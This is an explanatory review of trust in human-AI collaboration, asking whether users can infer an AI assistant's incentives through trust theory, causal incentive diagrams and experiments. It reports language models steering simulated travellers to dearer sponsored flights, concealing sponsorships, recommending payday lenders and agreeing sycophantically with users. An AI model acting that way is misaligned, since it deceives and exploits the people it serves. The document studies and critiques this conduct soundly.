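# Trust in human-AI collaboration and whether users can infer an AI system's incentives

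## Trust, reliance and the role of motive

People who work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to decide how far to depend on it. Researchers who study trust in human-AI collaboration ask how people decide this, what goes wrong when they depend on a system too much or too little, and what designers can do about it. The field draws on psychology, engineering and philosophy, and grew out of older work on trust between colleagues and in autopilots and factory controllers. Most researchers have asked whether a system is good at its job. They have paid less attention to what a company has built, trained or told the system to favour, and to whether users can find that out.

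For example, a traveller might ask a booking site's chatbot for a flight to Lisbon on Friday and get a recommendation. The company that owns the chatbot earns a commission from only some airlines, and it may have told the chatbot to favour them in an instruction the traveller does not see.

Trust here is the traveller's willingness to depend on the assistant, at the risk of buying an overpriced ticket, because she expects it to serve her well. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the assistant that would make her trust deserved. Reliance is the act of depending on the assistant, so she relies on it if she books the flight it recommends, whatever she thinks of it. Her trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how well the assistant serves her, so that she trusts a commission-driven assistant less than a neutral one.

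Trust and reliance often diverge. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they note that factors such as a shortage of time can affect whether one leads to the other. A traveller with four minutes before a meeting may book what an assistant recommends even if she thinks it is dishonest. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study whose participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements to a similar degree on the advice of either. Measuring either trust, with a questionnaire, or reliance, with a log of clicks, therefore gives only weak evidence of the other.

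### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Most psychological research on trust in AI borrows a model from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. They then asked what makes a party seem worth that risk, and settled on three grounds:

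- *Ability* is skill within a particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be hopeless with customers.
- *Benevolence* is the extent to which the truster believes the other party wants to do her good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive".
- *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A party devoted to profit at all costs is consistent enough, but lacks integrity in this sense unless the truster happens to accept that principle.

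Mayer and colleagues find the idea that motive matters separately from skill in earlier work, the 1953 Yale studies of persuasion, which traced a source's credibility to its expertise and to whether it had a reason to lie. They also note a parallel in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*.

Mayer and colleagues' model also holds that the three grounds for trust can vary independently, which they illustrate with a would-be mentor. A mentor with great knowledge and a spotless record may have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, and so may use the mistakes she confesses to him in whatever way helps the company most. Another mentor may be devoted to her but harm her career because he doesn't know who in the organisation should be told what.

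Predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news is predictable, and his staff learn to keep it to themselves. A travel assistant that always recommends the sponsored airline is predictable too. A traveller who knows this might work around it, but it gives her no reason to trust the assistant.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested an assistant almost exactly like this one. They gave language models a list of flights and a system prompt. The operator (the business deploying the model) writes this prompt as standing instructions, which the user may never see. It included a suggestion, not an order, to prioritise airlines that paid the operator commission. Each model chose between a cheaper flight with no sponsor and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than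 half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

Picking the lower of two prices takes very little ability, and in companion experiments the models rarely lied about a product's features. They could have served the traveller, but in many trials they favoured the sponsoring airline instead. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently. Because the travellers were simulated, the experiment shows the models' bias but not what real customers would make of it. The commercial setting is realistic, since *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) dates the first advertising pilot in ChatGPT to January 2026.

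### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two errors in how people rely on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the automation properly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly after too many false alarms. Lee and See give examples of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers, which reduced the benefits of installing them.

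Automation bias is one cause of misuse. It is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information from other sources, even when that information is right. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Everett and colleagues cite evidence from simulated flight tasks in which people made more errors of both kinds with automated recommendations than without.

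In all these cases, the problem is what the machine can do or how people judge its abilities. This focus makes sense for a cockpit or a paper mill, where designer, employer and operator want roughly the same outcome. Lee and See do include motive in their three grounds of trust, which are performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They match purpose to benevolence. But they expect an operator who learns the designer's intent to trust the system to achieve the goals it was designed for, whereas a user of the travel assistant could stop trusting it after learning the designer's intent.

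The usual definition of calibration rests on the same assumption. Lee and See define it as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, still speak of aligning trust with a system's "actual capabilities and limitations". Unless "limitations" is read very broadly, to include incentives, a traveller who completely trusts a highly capable, commission-driven assistant counts as perfectly calibrated, even though she overtrusts it relative to how well it serves her.

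Questionnaires also tend to overlook motive. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) reports that most existing studies measure trust as functionality, meaning whether a system is reliable, accurate or easy to use. It proposes a scale, based on surveys of nearly 3,000 people in China and the United States, with one factor for competence and another for benevolence and integrity. Older scales sometimes include a question about motive but do not separate it from questions about performance. Everett and colleagues point out that a widely used scale of trust in automation includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single set. A respondent who thought the travel assistant was clever but corrupt would therefore get a middling trust score.

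One of Lee and See's ideas, functional specificity, does apply well to biased systems. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. A sensible traveller might trust the assistant completely about departure times and hardly at all about which airline to choose. This distinction is difficult to learn from experience, though. A crew whose ship runs aground learns that the navigation failed, but a traveller with an overpriced ticket still gets to Lisbon, and several uneventful trips may well raise her trust in the recommendations that cost her money.

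### Trust in machines, or only reliance

Many philosophers would say that the traveller cannot trust the assistant. On the usual view, summarised in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and philosophers disagree about what that factor is. The standard example, from Annette Baier (1986), is that Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. In the retelling by Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), the neighbours might have been disappointed in Kant if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed their trust, because they had relied on his habits without trusting him to keep them up.

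Baier argues that trust differs from mere reliance because it involves relying on the other person's goodwill. Karen Jones adds the expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Russell Hardin requires the truster to believe that the other party's interests include the truster's own. Katherine Hawley drops the goodwill requirement and holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet that commitment.

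*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies the goodwill and motive accounts to machines. On these accounts, people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no goodwill and no motivation to act in their interests. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports that some writers go further and call it a category mistake to talk of trusting artefacts. It also reports the suspicion that "trustworthy AI" is a marketing ploy.

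Nejati-Mehr and colleagues make a more conditional claim. They argue that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person, and that betrayal is a fitting response when that person lets us down, whereas only frustration fits when an alarm clock or a climbing rope fails. They take no position on whether an AI system could ever be a person. They note that Simion and Kelp disagree, arguing that artefacts have functions, that functions bring norms, and that an artefact which fulfils its norms can count as trustworthy. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations. Simion and Kelp's view also raises a more practical worry for the traveller. If the company designed the assistant to sell sponsored seats, the assistant fulfils its function when it steers her towards one.

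Psychologists can accept the philosophers' point and still study trust in AI. In reply to the philosophers, Everett and colleagues distinguish whether software could really take part in a relationship of trust from whether people treat it as if it could. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that people attribute intent to AI systems and feel betrayed by them, which makes "reliance" seem too weak a word. The paper defines trust without requiring the machine to have real intent. The definition's central term is "contract", meaning any behaviour the user expects of the model, whether or not it is written down.

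- A model is *trustworthy* to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person *trusts* the model to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to the contract and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she sees no risk, there is no trust.
- Her trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's capability to keep the contract would change her trust.

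Trust is warranted only if it depends on the system's actual trustworthiness. Suppose a traveller trusts an AI travel assistant because its website looks expensive. Her trust is unwarranted even if the assistant is excellent, because it would stay the same if the recommendations got worse. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring trust, changing the model's actual trustworthiness, and measuring trust again. For the travel assistant, one could add a hidden commission and see whether travellers' trust changes.

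If trust requires a party with motives, "benevolence" applies literally only to people. The assistant has neither goodwill nor greed, but the managers of the booking company may have both, so they are the proper objects of trust or suspicion. Jacovi and colleagues accept much of this. In their account, a developer's intent shows in which contracts the model can keep, and anyone who trusts a model because she trusts its developer is placing interpersonal trust by proxy. But they exclude that kind of trust from their formal model and leave it to future work, even though the developer's incentives are what the traveller needs to know about.

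Under the contract account, benevolence can also be understood as one more contract, such as a commitment to recommend the flight that suits the traveller best, whatever the commission. An auditor can check whether the system keeps that commitment without deciding whether software has motives. *TourMart* (2026), an audit tool for AI travel agents, takes a similar approach. A software stand-in for the traveller evaluates the same travel bundles twice, once with a sales message from a model that knows about the commissions and once with a bare factual description. Comparing the two evaluations shows how far the sales message steers the stand-in.

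A contract covers only what someone expected, so the contract reading leaves out the help that a friend who wished the traveller well would give her in situations neither of them had foreseen. Both sides could still accept a modest sense of "benevolent", in which a system is benevolent to the extent that its outputs serve the user's interests even where somebody else would profit from a different output.

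### An argument in four premises

Whichever account of trust is right, the traveller has a practical interest in knowing whom the assistant serves. The hope that this knowledge would protect her rests on four premises:

1. Incentives bias a system's outputs in a regular way.
2. Users can find out what the incentives are.
3. Knowing the incentives lets users predict the bias.
4. Predicting the bias lets users correct it.

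Each premise can hold while the next one fails.

Users may be unable to detect a consistent bias. Wu and colleagues found the bias towards sponsored flights by running 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. A traveller gets only one recommendation. If it is the sponsored flight, she cannot tell from this alone whether it was recommended because of the commission or because it was the best option.

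A user may also know the incentive and still be unable to predict its effect. If the site disclosed that it earns commission from certain airlines, a careful reader would know the direction of the bias but very little about its size in her own case. Wu and colleagues gave every model the same kind of nudge, and the rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 28% to 83% among the three models quoted above. The rate also varied with the customer. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight 74% of the time to users who seemed well off and 27% of the time to users who seemed poor.

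Whether users can correct the errors they predict depends on the structure of the decision. Jacovi and colleagues describe a classifier that is right only half the time, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a classifier sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, and is right about nine in ten applicants in one half of the pool and one in ten in the other. Because there are only two possible answers, a loan officer who knows the pattern can accept the classifier's verdicts on the first half, reverse them on the second, and be right about 90% of the time.

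A traveller may have forty flights to Lisbon to choose from, and knowing that the assistant favours one airline does not tell her which of the others to take. *TourMart* notes that disclosure banners were made for ranked lists, where a customer can scan ten options and discount the sponsored ones. If a chatbot recommends a single flight in a paragraph of friendly prose, she has no other options in front of her once she discounts it. She could look up every fare elsewhere, and then she would not need to know the assistant's incentive or predict its bias. But she would also have stopped depending on the assistant, and Mayer and colleagues would call what remains cooperation without trust.

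## What an AI system's incentives are and how they bias its answers

To correct for an assistant's incentives, a traveller would first need to know what they are, and an assistant built on a large language model has more than one set. Usually one company builds the model and another puts it on a booking site. Each has its own reasons for preferring some answers to others, and training can add preferences that neither company chose. It helps to keep four layers apart:

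- The *developer's business model* is how the company that built the model makes money. It may sell access to other businesses, subscriptions to the public, or advertising.
- The *training signal* is whatever the developer used to score the model's answers during training, such as the verdicts of people who compared them.
- The *operator's instructions* are the booking site's system prompt. The site's own interest in commissions reaches the model through them.
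- The *learned objective* is the goal that best describes the finished model's behaviour. Training produces it, but nobody writes it down, and it may differ from what the developer meant to reward.

Somebody could in principle show the traveller a commission agreement, a set of rating guidelines or a system prompt. But no document records the learned objective, so even the developer has to infer it from what the model does.

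The layers can conflict. Suppose the traveller says she has always liked a certain airline, but one of its competitors pays the site commission. The site's instructions favour the competitor, while training on human ratings favours agreeing with her. The developer wants the site's business but also wants to avoid news reports that its model overcharges people. The flight that suits her best may be with a third airline that nobody has a reason to mention.

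Even a single layer of incentives can have opposing effects on an AI system's answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly chatbot company that sells both ad-free plans and plans with advertising. In the model, better answers make the ads alongside them more valuable, so advertising gives the company a reason to offer a useful service to people who would otherwise get none. But the company also gains from keeping its middle plans mediocre, because subscribers will then pay more for the ad-free one. These results follow from assumptions rather than data, but they suggest that users can infer less about a chatbot's answers from knowing it is funded by advertising than one might expect.

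A bad recommendation does not always come from an incentive. If an assistant recommends a flight at €400 when an equivalent one costs €210, the operator may have told it to favour that airline, or the developer may have trained it on material from a commercial partner. The model may be agreeing with a preference the user revealed. It may favour big carriers because they appear more often in its training text, which is a skew in the data rather than anyone's incentive. It may also have misread the fare.

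Someone with access to the system can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and running each version many times. They can delete the instruction, swap the airlines' names, or remove the traveller's remark about her favourite airline from the request. Random misreadings should push the answers in different directions across the runs, whereas a bias pushes them in the same direction. The traveller can't run this test because she has only one answer and no access to the instruction.

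### How training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, requires no advertiser and no hidden prompt. It can come out of the ordinary procedure by which developers make chatbots helpful, called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one.
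2. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. The usual assumption is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so a wider gap in score means a more lopsided vote.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot to write higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

Raters give higher scores to answers they like, so accuracy raises an answer's score only if raters notice it and care about it more than the answer's other appealing qualities.

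Suppose a user wrongly says that forty minutes is plenty of time to change planes at a large airport. Suppose also that 60% of raters who don't know the airport prefer an answer that agrees with her to one that warns her (the numbers are invented). The gap between the two answers' scores, $\Delta r$, is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. In the textbook version of step 3, the optimal chatbot multiplies its original odds of giving the agreeable answer by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A chatbot that used to agree half the time now agrees 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the warning.

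The 98% is only an illustration, because real training is messier and may stop well short of this optimum. If most raters knew the airport and rewarded the correction, the same procedure would train the model to give the warning. How sycophantic a model becomes therefore depends a good deal on what its raters could check. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that people comparing answers tended to prefer the ones that matched a user's stated views.

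Sycophancy is regular, as the first premise of the argument requires, but its direction varies with the user. Unlike a commission, which pushes every traveller towards the same airline, it pushes each traveller towards what she already thinks, so two friends with opposite opinions about a tight connection may both be reassured that they are right. Sycophancy may also suit the developer's business, since people probably return to a chatbot that agrees with them. In that case, the training signal and the business model reinforce each other without anyone having planned it.

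### Incentives as diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines "incentive" precisely using causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has one node for the system's decision, one for the utility it maximises, and others for whatever else matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision means that the system observes something before it decides.

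Their example is an algorithm that chooses posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them. Posts also affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks. The diagram therefore contains the path

posts → opinions → clicks,

and wherever a path runs from the decision through some variable to the utility, the diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on that variable. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, glosses the idea as a question: "What is the agent interested in and able to control?" Formally, the incentive exists on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy and given what the system observes,

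$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U],$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ alone behaved as though the system had made decision $d$. In the example, stirring up a user may make her clicks easier to predict, so the algorithm can gain by changing her opinions even though no designer asked for that. Everitt and colleagues propose to reward it for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's original tastes. Changing her opinions then gains the algorithm nothing.

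They also define a *response incentive*, which a system has on a variable if every optimal policy would decide differently under some change to that variable, whether or not the system observes it. In another of their examples, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects the grade, so the predictor has a response incentive on race even though race is not an input. It has no response incentive on gender, which is an input, because gender carries no information about grades in this imaginary cohort.

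The same method works on a travel assistant that a booking company trains to maximise revenue. The assistant observes commission rates, which affect revenue, so the diagram allows a response incentive on commission. The diagram also has a path from the recommendation to the traveller's beliefs about fares, and from there to her booking and the company's revenue. The assistant can therefore gain by influencing her beliefs, for instance by leaving out a cheaper flight. If the company instead earned a flat fee for every booking, the response incentive on commission would disappear, but the path through her beliefs would remain because the company would still earn more if she thought today's fares were a bargain.

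The diagrams show which incentives a design makes possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and that whoever draws a diagram has to know the causes. A designer often knows them, since many follow from the design, but a traveller usually doesn't. The definitions also describe an optimal system, and a trained model may fall short of the optimum or have learned a different objective.

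### Twenty-three models and a sponsor

The sponsored-flights experiment by Wu and colleagues directly tests the first premise at the layer of the operator's instructions. They set up seven conflicts of interest, the first being a choice between a cheap flight and an expensive one. They derived the seven from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation (roughly, be truthful, informative, relevant and clear) and from American rules on deceptive advertising. In five of them, a customer wants to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. One of the other two involves a maths problem and a sponsored tutoring service, and the other involves a person in financial trouble and a sponsored payday lender.

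The table shows how often, in per cent, three of the models acted against the customer. Most of the rates are averages over richer and poorer customers and over answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. The rates for praise, concealed sponsorship and concealed prices cover only answers in which the model brought up the sponsored flight.

| What the model did | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
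|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | 83 | 50 | 28 |
| Brought up a sponsored flight when the customer had asked to book another | 100 | 88 | 28 or more |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably | 96 | 36 | 2 |
| Concealed the sponsorship | 37 | 89 | 98 |
| Concealed the price | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Promoted a tutoring service after solving the problem itself | 47 | 0 | 25 |
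| Recommended the payday lender | over 60 | 71 | 0–1 |

GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored flights 94% of the time when it reasoned first and the customer seemed poor. The paper gives conflicting figures for Claude 4.5 Opus on this measure, the lowest of which is 28%.

Wu and colleagues drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline can't explain the results. Because the draw was random, an honest assistant would describe the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time, and less often once it considered the higher price. Grok's 96% rate of favourable descriptions is far above that, while GPT-5.1's 36% is not clearly a bias.

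No single ranking of the models holds across all seven conflicts. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the lender, but it also almost never told customers that a flight was sponsored. On average, the models concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time, with the worst cases mostly among older models such as GPT-3.5. They told no detectable lies about fares or stopovers, so a traveller could not discover a concealed sponsorship by checking those facts.

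*The customer's wealth.* The models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro showed one of the largest differences, at 74% against 27%. Its difference may be even larger, because the paper elsewhere gives its rate for poor customers as 0%, the only figure that fits its overall average of 37%. The customers also differed in their reasons for travel. The wealthy ones were going to Mumbai for a concert or a holiday, and the poor ones because a relative's care had fallen through or a landlord had called, so some of the difference may be a response to urgency.

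When models reasoned before answering, they recommended the sponsored flight to wealthy customers 17.5 percentage points more often on average. They recommended it to poor customers 9 points less often on average, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so this drop could be due to chance. Reasoning seems to have made the models better at judging who could afford to pay more.

*Commission.* In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the company would earn: 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted an equation for the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight:

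$$P = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_{\text{other}} - c_{\text{sponsored}}}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_{\text{sponsored}}\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The $c$ terms are the two fares, $w$ is the customer's wealth, and $r$ is the commission rate. $\alpha$ measures the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, $\beta$ its sensitivity to the customer's costs, and $\gamma$ its sensitivity to the company's earnings. Most models had a substantial baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor and responded to the customer's costs. Their response to commission was weak or erratic, and $\gamma$ was negative for some models. Wu and colleagues caution that a model that already recommends the sponsor nearly every time has little room to respond further.

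A system that maximised the company's revenue would have responded differently to a 1% commission than to a 20% commission. These models mostly did not, which suggests that they were following the gist of an instruction rather than pursuing the operator's profit. If so, the learned objective differed from the operator's incentive, and a user who discovered the exact commission would have learned little about how biased the answer was.

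Rewording the instruction made no significant difference, so the results don't depend on one phrasing. When given a more direct order to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%, unless the user first asked for a neutral comparison. So the first premise holds in a weak form, at least for incentives given as instructions. A sponsor in the prompt biases many models toward that sponsor, but the size of the bias depends on the model, the customer and the kind of favour the sponsor wants.

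### General chatbots without a sponsor

All these models were instructed to favour somebody. Tannenbaum (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* that a general chatbot without such an instruction may lean towards the buyer. He searched the first replies to 279 requests for purchase advice or recommendations, drawn from conversations with OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2025. Of these replies, 39% contained a hedge such as "it depends", 23% contained a phrase of recommendation, and none contained a phrase that moves a sale along, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In 2026, GPT-5.4's answers never contained such sales phrases when the prompt asked for a recommendation, but about 10% did when the prompt mentioned buying or booking.

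Tannenbaum's word counts show that ordinary chatbot answers don't read like a salesman's, but they are weak evidence that the advice was good. A chatbot could steer all 279 people to the worst product on the market without writing "add to cart", and the models that recommended overpriced flights to Mumbai did not need such phrases. Tannenbaum discloses that his employer, Aiso, has a commercial association with Javo, a specialised AI sales agent. Aiso could therefore benefit from the finding that general chatbots are poor at selling.

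He also ran a small experiment in which GPT-5-nano advised on five invented purchases, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a concrete next step in all five cases as a sales representative, compared with two as an assistant. In both roles, it picked a clearly suitable product in three cases. One buyer was looking for an office and mentioned possibly outgrowing it after six months. The assistant's advice was indecisive, while the sales representative recommended a 24-month contract. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but the result fits the flight experiments: a chatbot can be fairly neutral by default and lose that neutrality when an operator gives it a side to represent.

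### Advertising in deployed chatbots

How far the flight experiments apply to a real product depends on whether its model receives a similar instruction. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and the ads began in February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, they appear in the Free and low-cost Go tiers, and users can avoid them by paying for a higher tier or accepting fewer free messages. By 31 August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from 21 October, reported more than 100,000 advertisers, 89 countries and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

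OpenAI has promised since the launch that ads do not influence answers. Its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* adds that conversations stay private and that advertisers receive only aggregated data. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October the company repeated its promise about answers and said that it labels ads and has guardrails to help keep them out of sensitive conversations. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and has a language model nominate candidates.

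If that description is right, the conversation influences the ad but the ad does not influence the reply, and the flight experiments don't apply to ChatGPT's own answers. This separation applies when ChatGPT answers, and does not by itself stop advertising revenue from influencing what the developer rewards in training. Wu and colleagues did not test that slower route, since they used only prompts. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users can't tell whether somebody has tilted the answers towards a product without access to the training process. That is a reason to want an audit, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise.

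Other companies also sell advertising around AI answers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists Perplexity, which began experimenting with ads in 2024, along with Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus. According to Ji and colleagues, Google selects the ads in its AI Overviews using both the query and the generated answer, Microsoft uses signals from the conversation, and Meta uses people's exchanges with its AI to personalise ads across its apps. In each case, information passes from the conversation to the ad, so the answers could still be unbiased. These practices don't guarantee that, however, and OpenAI's promise applies only to OpenAI.

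The flight experiments apply most directly to businesses that license a model and write their own instructions. Wu and colleagues mention the assistants of Expedia, Booking.com and Trip.com as similar products, but they tested models with their own prompts, not those companies' systems. It is unknown how many operators include a sponsor in their prompts. OpenAI has moved closer to the experimental set-up with "Sponsored Agents", a format that its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced in September 2026. In tests of the format, a user who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The agent has an obvious incentive to favour its sponsor, though a traveller who has just clicked on an airline's ad has at least a clue about whose agent she is talking to.

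## What makes people trust an AI system

Most users judge an assistant by what they can observe: whether its earlier answers were right, how confident it sounds, what reasons it gives, whether it agrees with them, and what they had heard about it beforehand. Any of these cues can affect trust. But a cue helps users infer an assistant's incentives only if it is more common in assistants that serve them than in assistants that serve a sponsor. Fluent prose doesn't help because both kinds of assistant write it.

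Earlier researchers mostly asked the cruder question of whether people prefer advice from machines or humans. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*. People who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to choose a human forecaster instead, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible because seeing the errors put Dietvorst's participants off. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) cite both papers in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, but worry mainly about people who defer to AI when it is wrong. All of this research concerns trust in a system's ability, and the forecasting algorithms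 were not used to sell anything.

### Experienced accuracy and stated confidence

People can learn a good deal from an AI system's stated confidence if they find out each time whether it was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants judge the verdict. The AI was right half the time, so a participant who always trusted the AI would score 50%.

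Each participant used one of four AIs. The standard AI was usually right when its confidence was above 50%. That threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. The fourth AI's confidence was reversed, so a high score meant it was probably wrong. Between the first ten and last ten of 50 trials, participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with the standard AI, from 55% to 87% with the overconfident one, from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one, and from 42% to 69% with the reversed one.

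Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model in which a participant converts the AI's stated confidence, $c$, into her own estimate, $v$, of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is her baseline trust and $w$ is her sensitivity to the confidence score. After each trial she compares $v$ with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts $b$ and $w$ by a fraction of the error. At the start $b$ averaged 0.60 and $w$ averaged 0.69, so a typical participant would take 60% confidence as a 71% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, $b$ had fallen to −1.9 and $w$ had risen to about 2.8, so she would take 60% confidence as about a 32% chance.

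Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants with the reversed AI were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with under 15% for each of the other AIs. They had stopped believing the score but had not learned to invert it. People therefore seem able to discount a source that exaggerates, but much less able to use one whose signals are reversed.

All of this learning depended on feedback, and Li and Steyvers acknowledge that it would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma, and never told them the right answers. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it most. Participants rated their trust in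 each prediction and estimated its quality.

Over the 15 cases, participants' ratings got no closer to the system's real performance. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and which set they saw explained much more of the variation in ratings than what the researchers had told them about the system. Ventura and colleagues attribute this to the performance participants experienced. But participants didn't know which predictions were correct, so they may have been responding to how convincing the scores and maps looked.

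A traveller finds out whether an assistant gave her the right departure time, but not whether a better flight was available. The fares and stopovers in Wu and colleagues' flight experiments would have passed any check. That would have been a good reason to trust the assistant's facts, but not its choice of airline. Stated confidence has the same limit, because an assistant can be 99% sure of a departure time, and correct, whether it chose the flight to suit the traveller or to earn a commission.

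### Explanations and visible reasoning

Many chatbots display some of the text the model writes while working towards an answer. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects people who know something that the AI doesn't. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. For each candidate, they saw scores for education and experience, made a decision, read a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again. A formula determined which candidates were good hires, and participants earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

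For the second 20 candidates, participants also saw a personality-fit score, which had the largest weight in the formula. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. One group saw a message that the AI was thinking but no reasoning. Another saw a brief passage of reasoning, and a third saw a longer passage with three separate ways of reaching the recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
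|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, first 20 candidates (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreed with the AI, knowing personality fit (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

For the first 20 candidates, the AI was better at the task than an unaided participant, so agreeing with it more was sensible. For the second 20, participants had the better information, but those who saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with it more. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning persuaded people instead of helping them decide when to defer. The effect is a few percentage points, and part of their smaller gain in accuracy may come from starting higher, because agreeing more had already helped a little with the first 20 candidates. The reasoning did contain the information participants needed, since a careful reader could have seen that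 the AI was weighing only education and experience.

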